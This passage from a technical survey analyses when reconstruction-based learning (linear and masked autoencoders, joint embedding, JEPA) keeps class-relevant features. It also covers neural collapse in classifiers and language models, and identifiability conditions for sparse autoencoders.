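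A problem arises when there are fewer classes than latents. With ten classes and 50 latents, $Y^\top Y$ has at most ten eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, and the other 40 can be any vectors orthogonal to those. If only the ten count, the overlap can never reach 50 dimensions, so no ten-class task could be aligned with a 50-latent code. The proposition makes sense only if the overlap has to reach 50 dimensions for some choice of the other 40, which means that the top-50 eigenspace of $X^\top X$ must contain the ten label patterns. Even then, $\lambda$ must be above zero, because without a reconstruction term nothing determines what the 40 spare latents encode.

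The proposition is also too strict when the labels are not an exact linear function of the inputs. For example, if one class contains (1.5, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.1) and the other contains (−0.5, −0.1) and (−1.5, 0.1), axis 1 has the most variance and axis 2 is uncorrelated with the label, so a one-latent encoder uses axis 1 whatever $\lambda$ is. But the first coordinates (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5) are not proportional to the labels (1, 1, −1, −1), so the eigenspaces share no dimension and the tasks are misaligned according to the proposition. Replacing $Y$ with its best linear prediction from $X$ fixes this. For codes with at least as many latents as classes, the repaired proposition is the same as the condition on class averages derived above.

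For cases in between, Balestriero and LeCun define a score. Let $r_i$ be the list of all examples' coordinates along $u_i$, scaled to length one, and let $D$ be the number of input dimensions. Then

$$\text{alignment}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} \lVert Y^\top Y r_i \rVert^2}{\sum_{i \le D} \lVert Y^\top Y r_i \rVert^2}$$

The printed formula uses the directions $u_i$ where it should use the lists $r_i$, so the matrix sizes don't match, but the code in the paper's appendix uses the lists. When classes are equally common, the score equals $R_k / R_D$, the share of the achievable linear fit that the top $k$ directions provide. Because it is only a share, a high score does not mean that the classes are easy to separate. For a one-latent code, the score is 0 in the top row of the table, 1 in the bottom row, and 0.07 in the example with $m = (0.5, 0.5)$.

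### Non-linear encoders

Balestriero and LeCun extend the analysis to deep networks in Theorem 2. They state that if the encoder is flexible enough, the linear and non-linear problems are equivalent at the start of training for any decoder, and throughout training for a linear decoder. Their proof in the appendix covers only linear decoders.

For pure reconstruction with a linear decoder, no non-linear encoder can beat PCA. The decoder's outputs lie in a $K$-dimensional subspace however complicated the encoder is, and the closest point in that subspace to an input is its projection, which a linear encoder can compute. With a label term in the loss, linear and non-linear encoders are less closely equivalent, because a flexible encoder can memorise the label of each training example and a linear encoder cannot.

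This result hardly constrains SAEs, even though their decoders are also linear. An SAE usually has more atoms than the activation has dimensions, so its atoms can span the whole space, and it can use different atoms for different inputs.

A restricted non-linear encoder can also find structure that PCA misses. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) built data from two hidden variables, $a$ and $b$. The variable $a$ adds variance along one direction. The variable $b$ acts along another, but they rescaled the data so that this direction has no more variance than pure noise. The two variables are uncorrelated but dependent. For example, $b$ might tend to be positive when $|a|$ is large.

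The covariance matrix contains no information about $b$'s direction, so a linear autoencoder misses it. An autoencoder with a single non-linear latent can learn both directions if its activation function suits the dependence between $a$ and $b$. ReLU works when the average of $a^2b$ is not zero, with some exceptions. Tanh fails in that case but works when the first non-zero average is that of $a^3b$.

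The non-linear autoencoder has the higher reconstruction error on new data. This fits the argument about linear decoders, because its decoder is also linear. PCA therefore has the lowest possible error, and the fixed activation function keeps the network from reaching it. If a label depended on $b$, the non-linear autoencoder would have the better features despite its higher error.

### Do images meet the condition?

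Balestriero and LeCun calculated the alignment score for seven image data sets. For images without backgrounds, the score was high even when the code had only 20% as many dimensions as the input. It was lower for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs in ten classes. This fits the condition on class averages, since more classes usually need more directions. On TinyImageNet, a more varied collection of 64-by-64 photographs, the score rose linearly with the number of dimensions in the code and reached its maximum only when the code was as large as the input.

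They interpret this as severe misalignment, which is fair if the code is small. But a straight line means each direction contributes equally to the fit, so it does not show that high-variance directions are less informative than low-variance ones. Labels assigned at random would also give a straight line on average, because the score measures fit to the training labels.

Their best-known experiment is more direct. They projected every TinyImageNet training and test image onto a subset of the data set's principal directions and trained a small convolutional network, ResNet9, to classify the results. Test accuracy was 45% with the top directions, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which explained only 20%. (The two sets of directions overlap, so the variance percentages add up to more than 100.) The bottom directions also gave higher accuracy on their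 other data sets, except those without backgrounds.

The experiment shows convincingly that pixel variance is a poor guide to what a classifier needs. It is weaker evidence that the top directions are uninformative, because the bottom set contains far more directions. Ghandikota, in *The ’Ill-Posed’ Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, a Brown University senior thesis that Balestriero advised, describes the variances of natural images as falling off like $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 1.2 and 2.2. TinyImageNet images have 12,288 pixel values. At $\alpha = 1.2$, the top 90% of the variance would take about 1,050 directions, and the bottom 20% would include all but about 200. At $\alpha = 1.6$, the top 90% would take 26 directions, and the bottom 20% would include all but eight. On these estimates, the network reached 55% accuracy using at least eleven times as many directions as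 it used to reach 45%, so each top direction may well carry more class information than each bottom one.

Balestriero and LeCun also found that deep autoencoders learn high-variance directions first and low-variance ones much later. They measured this by projecting the networks' reconstructions onto the principal directions at different points in training. Simple linear regression behaves the same way. Each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the error along $u_k$ by roughly $1 - \eta s_k$, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes about a hundred times as many steps. An autoencoder wide enough to keep a class direction may therefore still not have learned it if training stops early. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why some reconstruction-trained models keep improving as classifiers long after their output looks good.

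These results come from *How Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Follow-up work has tended to build on them. In *From Pixels to Components*, Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025) show examples in which the top principal components hold an image's colours and the bottom ones its edges, and they use PCA to design a new training task. Ghandikota trains hundreds of autoencoders in a thesis but relies on the earlier work for the claim that pixel variance and class information conflict. Neither study repeats the projection experiment with equal numbers of directions, which would be the obvious check.

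### Activations under neural collapse

The condition can be much easier to meet for the activations of a trained classifier than for pixels. The labels used in training partly determine the variances of the activations, whereas pixel variances come from lighting, backgrounds and cameras.

The extreme case is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and which concerns the last layer before the output. According to *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026), the variation within each class disappears late in the training of an image classifier, and the class averages settle into a regular simplex, meaning they are equally long and equally far apart. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) lists two further properties: the output weights line up with the class averages, and the network comes to assign each input to the class with the nearest average.

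If collapse is complete, the condition holds automatically. Let $m_1, \dots, m_C$ be the averages of $C$ equally common classes, measured from the overall average. With no variance within classes,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} m_c m_c^\top$$

This matrix has zero variance in every direction orthogonal to all the class averages. The averages sum to zero, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions, and they span exactly $C-1$ when they form a regular simplex. In that case, the top $C-1$ principal directions span the same space as the class averages. A linear autoencoder with $C-1$ latents then reconstructs every activation perfectly, and a linear probe on its code separates every class from the rest.

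The individual latents still need not match classes. If the class averages form a regular simplex and have length $r$, their variance is $r^2/(C-1)$ along every direction in their span. PCA therefore does not favour any set of axes within that span, and Kunin and colleagues showed that an unregularised autoencoder would not settle on particular axes either. Each latent can also match at most one class, because a class can be alone above a threshold only if it has the highest value on that latent. So $C-1$ latents leave at least one class without a latent of its own. With three classes, for example, the averages lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and at most two of the classes can have their own latent.

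Real networks collapse only approximately, so nuisance variation can still displace a class direction from the code. With $C-1$ latents, this happens when a nuisance direction at right angles to the class averages has variance greater than $r^2/(C-1)$ plus the within-class variance along that class direction. With $r = 1$, the first term is 0.11 for ten classes and 0.001 for 1,000, so with 1,000 classes a single modest source of nuisance variation could displace a class direction.

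Complete collapse helps with the labels the network trained on but destroys information about all others. If a network that sorts cats from dogs gives every cat the same activation, no autoencoder can recover from that activation whether the cat was indoors. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that collapse also appears on the training data of networks trained with random labels, so the labels need not be meaningful.

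The behavior of earlier layers, where researchers often train autoencoders, is less clear. *On the Implicit Bias* reports that effective depth, a measure of how early in a network the classes become separable, tends towards roughly the same value in sufficiently deep networks, however many layers they have. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) also studies these layers. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) argues that collapse is the best solution for the two kinds of network in its title, while *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) questions whether collapse across many layers is optimal.

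### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a large vocabulary. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) studied neural collapse in this setting. A regular simplex of $C$ points needs $C-1$ dimensions, which language models usually lack. Abrahao gathered statistics on up to 26,000 tokens, at least a dozen for every dimension of the activation. The derivation for image classifiers therefore does not apply to individual tokens, though it could apply to a few broad categories of tokens.

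Abrahao measured how far 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, are from collapse. He took activations from near the end of each model, grouped them by the token that came next, and clustered the tokens into ten categories. The variance splits as follows:

| Source of variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Context, for the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
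| Differences between tokens in a category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Differences between categories | 4–12% | 28% |

Abrahao treats GPT-2 XL as a degenerate case. In the other 13 models, most of the variance is within classes, whether the classes are tokens or categories, and larger models are not consistently closer to collapse. Collapse also does not increase steadily with training. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

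Abrahao argues that the models need this variance. Consider a category of two tokens, and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to one of them within the category. If the right choice depends on context, $q$ must vary from one activation to the next, and the model computes $q$ from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. He proves that the within-category variance is then at least

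$$\frac{16\,\bar{q}(1-\bar{q})}{R^2}\, I$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average of $q$, $R$ is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector, and $I$ is the information that the context gives about which token to choose. If $\bar{q} = 0.5$, $R = 2$ and $I = 0.5$ nats, the variance must be at least 0.5. For larger categories, the general version is still a conjecture.

He also tested a sharper form of the bound, on the variance of the weighted sum itself. It held for all 286 pairs of tokens he measured, but the typical variance was 21 times the minimum the bound allows. So the bound explains why a category cannot collapse completely, but not why so much variance remains.

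PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so it can keep the categories even if they account for only 4–12% of the total. Ten category averages span at most nine dimensions. Suppose that differences between categories make up 9% of the variance, spread evenly over those nine dimensions, and that context makes up 85%, spread evenly over 1,000. Each category direction then has 1% of the variance and each context direction less than 0.1%, so a linear autoencoder with nine latents would keep all the categories. If a few context directions each had more than 1%, the autoencoder would keep those before the category directions. Abrahao's totals are compatible with either outcome, so it remains an open question whether a linear autoencoder would keep the categories in these models.

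## How noise, masking and latent prediction change which features are learned

A linear autoencoder keeps the directions of highest variance, which in photographs are often not the ones that separate the classes. One remedy is to corrupt each input, by adding noise or hiding part of it, and train the autoencoder to output the clean version. Heavily corrupted directions are of little use for reconstructing the original, so the autoencoder is less likely to keep them. This helps a classifier if the corruption mainly affects variation unrelated to the class, but can harm it if the corruption mainly affects the features that distinguish the classes.

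A denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct an input $x$ from a corrupted copy $x'$ by minimizing the average of $\lVert D(E(x')) - x \rVert^2$. A masked autoencoder (MAE) corrupts an image by hiding patches, typically 75% of them. Its encoder receives only the visible patches, and its loss measures error only on the hidden ones.

### The linear case

Suppose the encoder and decoder are linear, the noise is independent of the input, and the coordinates of both data and noise are uncorrelated along the same perpendicular axes. In this section, $\lambda$ is the variance of the clean data along an axis and $s$ is the variance of the noise added there. If the code keeps the axis, the best linear guess at the clean coordinate is the noisy coordinate multiplied by $\lambda/(\lambda+s)$, which leaves an average error of $\lambda s/(\lambda+s)$. If the code drops the axis, the error is $\lambda$.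 Keeping the axis therefore saves

$$\lambda - \frac{\lambda s}{\lambda+s} = \frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda+s}$$

and an autoencoder with $K$ latents keeps the $K$ axes with the highest scores. Without noise the score is $\lambda$, which gives principal component analysis again.

For a fixed $s$, the score rises with $\lambda$, so adding the same amount of noise to every axis never changes the order of the axes. Noise proportional to the variance doesn't change it either, because $s = c\lambda$ gives a score of $\lambda/(1+c)$. Other noise can change the order. For example, if a nuisance axis has variance 4 and the class axis has variance 1, a one-latent autoencoder keeps the nuisance axis when there is no noise. Adding noise of variance 20 to the nuisance axis alone lowers its score to 16/24, or about 0.67, while the class axis still scores 1, so the autoencoder keeps the class axis instead.

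Switching the order takes strong noise. With no noise on the class axis, the noise variance on the nuisance axis must exceed $\lambda_n(\lambda_n/\lambda_c - 1)$, where $\lambda_n$ and $\lambda_c$ are the nuisance and class variances. In the example, this threshold is 12, three times the nuisance variance. If the nuisance variance were 100 times the class variance, the threshold would be 99 times the nuisance variance.

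Balestriero and LeCun solve the linear problem for any kind of corruption in their Theorem 3. Let $X$ hold the clean inputs as columns, let $\bar{X}$ be the average of the corrupted copies $X'$, and let $G$ be the average of $X'X'^\top$. The best encoder spans the $K$ leading solutions $v$ of the problem of maximising

$$\frac{v^\top \bar{X} X^\top X \bar{X}^\top v}{v^\top G\, v}$$

With independent noise along the data's own axes, this ratio is $\lambda^2/(\lambda+s)$ up to a constant. Their Corollary 3.1 covers isotropic Gaussian noise, which has the same variance in every direction. Such noise leaves the best linear classifier on the code unchanged for any noise level and any labels, by the argument about order given above. The paper's abstract describes this more broadly as a proof that additive Gaussian noise does not help. But the proof requires equal noise in all directions, and Gaussian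 noise of variance 20 on the nuisance alone does help. The corollary also covers only linear autoencoders.

### Hiding patches

Masking also acts like added noise, but the size of the noise depends on the data. If each patch stays visible with probability $p$, dividing the masked image by $p$ gives the clean image plus zero-mean noise. The covariance of this noise is the data covariance multiplied by $(1-p)/p$ within a patch, and zero between patches. If the patches are single pixels and all pixels have the same variance, the noise is isotropic, and by the argument behind Corollary 3.1, masking does not change which features a linear autoencoder learns.

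Masking larger patches can favour features that the patches share. Suppose an image has four patches of two pixels each. The first pixel of every patch carries the same class signal, with variance 1, and the second carries a nuisance that is independent in each patch, with variance 5. Across the four patches, the class signal has a total variance of 4, which is less than the variance of each nuisance, so an ordinary one-latent autoencoder keeps one of the nuisances. Hiding 75% of the patches makes $(1-p)/p$ equal to 3. The class direction then scores $16/(4+3) \approx 2.29$ and each nuisance scores $25/(5+15) = 1.25$, so the autoencoder keeps the class signal. Hiding a little over a quarter of the patches is enough to produce this change. If the label depended on one of the nuisances instead, the same mask would make the autoencoder discard it.

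Balestriero and LeCun found that the effect of masking depends on the data. They used their formula to calculate how masking changes the alignment score, which is the share of the achievable linear fit to the labels that the code provides. They tried patches of 1×1, 2×2 and 4×4 pixels and hid up to 99% of them. Masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100, where it was poor without masking, but on ArabicDigits, where it was already good, every patch size except 1×1 made it worse. The best patch size varied with the data set, and the benefit shrank as the code grew. Someone without labels can use the theorem to check whether a given corruption changes the code, but not whether the change is an improvement.

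Masking makes a large difference in deep networks. *How Mask Matters* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2022) reports that a linear probe on an MAE reached 61.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 17.4% for the same network trained without masks.

### Comparing codes instead of inputs

Joint embedding trains an encoder to give similar codes to two corrupted copies of the same input, without using a decoder. Giving every input the same code would do this perfectly, so the method also needs a way to keep the codes varied. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, require the code's coordinates to be uncorrelated and each to have an average square of 1, and they solve the linear versions of joint embedding and reconstruction exactly.

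When data and noise share the same axes, their solution for reconstruction gives the score $\lambda^2/(\lambda+s)$ again. For joint embedding, take a latent that reads one axis. Once its average square is scaled to 1, the average squared difference between its values on the two copies is $2s/(\lambda+s)$. The best axes are those with the smallest difference, which are the ones with the largest

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+s}$$

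This is the fraction of the corrupted coordinate's variance that comes from the data. Multiplying an axis and its noise by the same factor does not change this fraction, so large scale alone does not favor a nuisance feature.

The table compares the two scores when the class variance is 1 and the code has one latent.

| Nuisance variance | Noise on nuisance | Noise on class | Reconstruction scores (nuisance, class) | Reconstruction keeps | Joint-embedding scores (nuisance, class) | Joint embedding keeps |
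|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0.67, 0.05 | nuisance | 0.17, 0.05 | nuisance |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2, 1 | nuisance | 0.50, 1 | class |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0.67, 1 | class | 0.17, 1 | class |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18, 0.50 | class | 0.71, 0.50 | nuisance |

In the second row, joint embedding drops the nuisance with a third of the noise that reconstruction would need, and any amount would be enough if it fell only on the nuisance. In the last row, the noise falls mostly on the class. Reconstruction still keeps the class because the class has more variance, while joint embedding keeps the nuisance.

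Van Assel and colleagues derive exact thresholds for this comparison. In their model, each input has important features along $k$ axes and nuisance variation along the others, and the code has $k$ latents. Important axis $j$ has variance $\lambda_j$, and nuisance axis $i$ has variance $\nu_i$. The corruption adds general-purpose noise, with variance $\theta_i$ on axis $i$. It also adds noise with the same distribution as the nuisance, multiplied by $\alpha$, which they call the alignment between the corruption and the irrelevant features. Nuisance axis $i$ therefore receives noise of total variance $\theta_i + \alpha^2\nu_i$.

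With unlimited data, reconstruction learns the same encoder as it would from inputs without any nuisance if and only if (Proposition 4.3)

$$\alpha^2 > \max_i\left(\frac{\nu_i}{\eta^2} - \frac{\theta_i}{\nu_i} - 1\right), \qquad \eta^2 = \min_j \frac{\lambda_j^2}{\lambda_j+\theta_j}$$

The condition requires every nuisance axis to score below the weakest important one. For joint embedding, the corresponding condition (Proposition 4.4) is

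$$\alpha^2 > \max_i\left(\frac{1}{\delta} - \frac{\theta_i}{\nu_i} - 1\right), \qquad \delta = \min_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\theta_j}$$

Only the first term in the brackets differs. It grows with the nuisance variance for reconstruction but not for joint embedding. With $\nu = 4$, $\lambda = 1$ and no general-purpose noise, $\alpha^2$ must exceed 3 for reconstruction but only 0 for joint embedding.

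Joint embedding therefore needs less alignment than reconstruction when every $\nu_i$ is above $\eta^2/\delta$, and more when every $\nu_i$ is below it. If the general-purpose noise is equal on all the important axes, $\eta^2/\delta$ is the variance of the weakest important axis. In that case, reconstruction is preferable when every nuisance is weaker than every important feature, which is also when plain principal component analysis would work. When some $\nu_i$ are above $\eta^2/\delta$ and others are below it, the result does not determine which method needs less alignment.

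More unlabelled data cannot make up for poor alignment in either method. A supervised linear model does not need alignment if it has enough data, because the labels show which variation is irrelevant.

Van Assel and colleagues confirmed these patterns with linear models on MNIST digits with weak or strong added noise. They then compared deep networks on ImageNet-100 under increasingly severe image corruption. BYOL and DINO are joint-embedding methods. The table gives linear-probe accuracy at the mildest and worst severity.

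| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 66.7% → 58.7% | 67.2% → 56.4% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 12.4% |
| DINO | 68.7% → 60.2% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 10.5% |
| MAE | 64.9% → 46.8% | 61.6% → 44.8% | 64.1% → 51.3% | 25.1% |

The MAE lost about twice as much accuracy, as the theory predicts for strong nuisance variation. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of predicting codes instead of pixels, because these methods normally also corrupt images differently. DINO and BYOL crop and recolour them, while an MAE hides patches.

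### Predicting one part from another

The linear results concern variance. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, use a different condition, which also works for non-linear networks. Split each example into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and train a network to predict $X_2$ from $X_1$. With squared error, the ideal prediction is the average of $X_2$ given $X_1$. Now assume that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the label $Y$ is known. Then

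$$\psi(x_1) = \sum_y P(Y=y \mid X_1=x_1)\; a_y$$

where $a_y$ is the average of $X_2$ in class $y$.

One example uses images of deserts, forests and seas, with the black-and-white image as $X_1$ and its colours as $X_2$. If a black-and-white image is 70% likely to be a desert and 30% likely to be a forest, the best prediction is a 70:30 mixture of the average desert colours and the average forest colours. A linear map can recover these proportions, which are the class probabilities, from the mixture. A linear classifier on the prediction can therefore match the best possible classifier on $X_1$, even if the best classifier is a complicated function of the raw pixels.

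For this to work, Lee and colleagues require the class averages to be linearly independent, which is stricter than necessary. The readout still works in their two-class example, where the averages are $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and so are not independent. If the probe has an intercept, it is enough that no average is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding to 1.

An ordinary autoencoder is the case $X_2 = X_1$. The two parts are then as dependent as they can be, and the ideal prediction is the input itself, so predicting it makes classification no easier.

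Lee and colleagues acknowledge that exact independence is rare. To relax it, they allow an additional hidden variable $Z$. For the task of filling in the front of a building from its surroundings, $Z$ might include the architectural style and the position of the windows. They then bound the error of a linear probe by a quantity of order

$$\sigma^2\frac{d_2}{n_2} + \frac{\epsilon_{CI}^2 + \epsilon_{pre}^2}{\beta^2}$$

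ignoring logarithms. Here $d_2$ is the number of coordinates in $X_2$, $n_2$ is the number of labelled examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels. The term $\epsilon_{CI}$ measures the dependence that remains once $Y$ and $Z$ are known, $\epsilon_{pre}$ measures how far the trained network is from the ideal prediction, and $\beta$ is larger when $X_2$ is more strongly related to $Y$ and $Z$. More labels reduce only the first term. $Z$ cannot absorb all the dependence either, because with $k$ classes and $m$ values of $Z$ the theorem needs $d_2 \ge km$.

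The assumption holds exactly in a topic model, a statistical model of text in which each document has its own mixture of $k$ topics and its words are independent draws from that mixture. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the word counts in the two halves of a document, and the label is a linear function of the estimated topic mixture, then $\epsilon_{CI}$ is zero and the number of labels needed grows only in proportion to $k$.

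The analysis also covers a joint-embedding version, which learns codes for the two parts that agree as closely as possible. Its error is small if either part alone nearly determines the label and the two parts do not share too much other information.

### Theories of masked autoencoders

In an MAE, $X_1$ is the visible part of the image and $X_2$ the hidden part. Zhang and colleagues replace the independence assumption with an argument about overlap. If two images differ in their visible patches but have the same hidden patches, the network has to give the same output for both. They prove that, apart from a constant and the error the network would make on plain autoencoding, the MAE loss is at least half of an alignment loss, which is low when the outputs for such pairs are similar. So a low MAE loss implies that such pairs have similar outputs, and similar codes too if the decoder neither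 stretches nor shrinks distances too much.

They then bound the classification error. The bound is lower when the training loss is low, the network is good at plain autoencoding, and hiding patches rarely changes the class an image appears to belong to. It applies to a modified MAE with an extra penalty for giving unrelated images similar codes, and it includes unspecified constants, so it doesn't give an actual error rate. The penalty raised the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet-100 from 61.2% to 67.5% in one network and from 64.4% to 72.8% in a larger one.

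A weakness of this theory is that two photographs almost never have identical hidden patches, especially when three-quarters of the image is hidden, so the theory's links between images have to represent near matches. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured distances between masked images. The ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance between classes was lowest when they hid 70% of the patches, close to the usual 75%.

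Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, assume that images come from a hierarchy of hidden variables. High-level variables, such as what the object is, produce lower-level ones, such as texture, and these produce the pixels. Each step is invertible. They prove that each mask has a unique smallest set of hidden variables that accounts for everything the visible and masked parts of the image share. An ideal MAE whose code has the right size recovers this set up to an invertible function. If the label depends only on variables in the set, the code satisfies retention. However, the invertible function may be non-linear, so the result does not guarantee that a linear readout can recover the label.

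The mask determines which variables are in the set. If it hides only a small patch, the neighbouring patches share that patch's texture, so the set includes low-level variables. If it hides almost everything, the few visible patches may all lie on one branch of the hierarchy and share only low-level variables with the rest. High-level variables are therefore easiest to learn at intermediate masking ratios. On ImageNet, Kong and colleagues found that hiding 90% of the patches gave representations similar to those from hiding 10%. Zhang and colleagues' theory also favours intermediate masks, but on the grounds that extreme masking makes different classes start to look alike.

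### Predicting codes

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) combines masking with joint embedding. It encodes the visible part of an input and predicts the code of the hidden part rather than its pixels. The target therefore changes as the encoder learns, unlike the fixed $X_2$ in Lee and colleagues' main theorem.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, describe images as sums of small local patterns. If a mask covers a pattern completely, the visible pixels hold no trace of it, whereas scattered masks and thin strips leave part of most patterns visible. On ImageNet-100, a linear probe reached 64.3% after training with block masks, 40.8% with random masks and 40.3% with strips, although the strips matched the blocks in area and were equally contiguous. Mask choice changed accuracy by 25 points when the network predicted codes but by only 7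 when it predicted pixels. When they froze the network that produces the target codes, the gap between random and block masks fell from 19 points to 1.5. Mask shape therefore seems to matter mostly because it affects the targets, an effect that theories with a fixed target leave out.

Hiding less of the input can improve accuracy, even in a JEPA. On UCF101, a set of video clips, Xie and Alanwar started from the masks of an existing video model and made 100 of the hidden pieces visible. Accuracy rose from about 36% to 48.7%.

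When the code is too small to hold every feature, the network also has to leave some out. *Predictive Closure* (2026) argues that it selects features in sets rather than individually. The paper's main example is a traffic light, which is hard to predict but useful for predicting what the cars will do. In artificial image sequences, a feature like this became easier to read from the code as it became more useful for predicting other features. Strengthening the links within one set of features could also push a competing set out of the code, even though the links within that set had not changed. A class variable can therefore disappear from the code without any change in its own predictability.

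None of these methods determines what an individual latent means. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that a JEPA with zero prediction error can still mix its latents by any invertible matrix, as a linear autoencoder can. The linear joint-embedding solution of Van Assel and colleagues still allows any rotation. Better corruption can therefore improve retention and linear readout, but a sparse readout or a single-latent match requires a further constraint, such as sparsity.

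### What could carry over to activations

People know in advance that cropping or recolouring a photograph of a dog still leaves a photograph of a dog, but no similar class-preserving change is obvious for activations. The scores above are also at best a rough guide to how noise would affect an SAE, because an SAE is not a linear autoencoder.

Generic noise looks unpromising because isotropic noise and noise with the same covariance as the activations both leave the order of directions unchanged. Hiding random coordinates is unlikely to do much better. A concept's direction usually spreads over many coordinates, so a mask would weaken all concepts about equally, whereas masking an image affects local textures and whole objects differently. Predicting half of the coordinates from the other half has a similar problem, because the two halves would share nearly every concept, not just the class.

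Noise aimed at a known nuisance is more promising. Running a text and its paraphrase through a language model gives two activations that differ mainly because of wording, and many such pairs would give an estimate of the nuisance covariance. This suits a label such as the text's subject but would damage a label such as its tone. Reconstruction would also need a lot of noise if the concept is rare. A concept that is on in 1% of inputs with strength 1 has variance 0.0099, so a linear autoencoder would drop a nuisance of variance 1 in favour of the concept only if the added noise had about 100 times the nuisance's variance. Joint embedding would need very little noise, provided the noise did not affect the concept.

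The argument of Lee and colleagues carries over most naturally to language model activations, because documents already come in parts. One could train a network to predict the average activation over the second half of a document from the average over the first. The language model would have to process the halves separately, because otherwise the second half's activations would contain information from the first. If the halves are nearly independent given the document's language and subject, the prediction should make language and subject linearly readable. It would lose a class that changes from word to word, such as whether the current token is a digit, because the first half gives almost no information about where digits will appear in the second.

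## Theorems on when sparse dictionaries recover the underlying concepts

If a class is one of the concepts that make up the activations, an SAE that recovers that concept has a single latent that matches the class. Linear autoencoders and joint embedding don't guarantee this, because their latents can be mixed or rotated without increasing the training loss. Limiting how many latents fire can remove this ambiguity, and several theorems give conditions under which it does.

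### Restricted isometry with a known dictionary

Recovering the concepts' strengths is easier when their directions are already known, but it can still fail if different sparse codes produce the same activation. For example, suppose four atoms point along the spokes of an open umbrella. Each pair of opposite spokes adds up to the same vector along the handle, so we can't tell from an activation in that direction which pair is active.

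Restricted isometry rules out such collisions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every code $z$ with at most a given number of non-zero entries, where $D$ is the dictionary. Peng and colleagues need only the lower half, $\lVert Dz\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert z\rVert$, for codes with up to $2k$ non-zero entries. The 2 is there because the argument compares two codes. If two codes with $k$ non-zero entries each give the same activation, their difference has at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $D$ maps it to zero. The inequality then forces the difference itself to be zero. It also limits the effect of errors, since two such codes that both reconstruct an activation to within a distance $\epsilon$ are at most $2\epsilon/\gamma$ apart.

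The condition excludes near-duplicate atoms. If two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the code that adds one and subtracts the other has length 1.41 but produces a vector of length 0.14, so $\gamma$ is at most 0.1. The infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues described, with an atom for every possible direction, therefore fails the condition.

Random directions satisfy the lower half with high probability if the number of dimensions is a large enough multiple of $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of atoms. Checking a particular dictionary is harder, because with 4,096 atoms and $k = 40$ there are about $10^{170}$ sets of 80 atoms to examine.

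### When the dictionary is unknown

An SAE also has to learn the directions, and restricted isometry alone does not determine them. If tennis and Wimbledon always appeared together at equal strength, one atom pointing between their two directions would reconstruct the data as well as two atoms. The concepts must also appear in enough different combinations in the data.

If the codes are varied enough, only one dictionary with the true number of atoms and the true sparsity fits the data exactly, apart from the order of its atoms. Peng and colleagues cite *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2015) among the works that established this.

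The reason is geometric. Suppose each input has two active concepts. Activations that combine tennis with French fill a plane, and those that combine tennis with questions fill another. A rival dictionary that uses two atoms per input needs a pair of atoms in each plane. The two planes meet only along the tennis direction, so the atom shared by the two pairs must point in that direction.

This shows that the right dictionary is unique, but an SAE must still find it by gradient descent, and its encoder must compute each code with one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU or TopK step.

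### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong atoms

Without a limit on the number of active latents, an SAE can reconstruct perfectly and recover none of the underlying concepts. For example, suppose four concepts point north, south, east and west in a plane, only one is on at a time, and an SAE has four ReLU latents that point north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. When the east concept is on with strength 1, the north-east and south-east latents each fire at 0.71, and their atoms, scaled by 0.71, add up to the original activation. The same happens for the other three concepts. No atom matches a concept, and if the concepts are equally common, the best latent for "east" has an F1 of only 0.67, because it also fires for either north or south.

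If only one latent is allowed to fire, these diagonal atoms leave a squared error of 0.5 on every input, while atoms along the true directions leave no error. In this example, the sparsity limit identifies the concepts.

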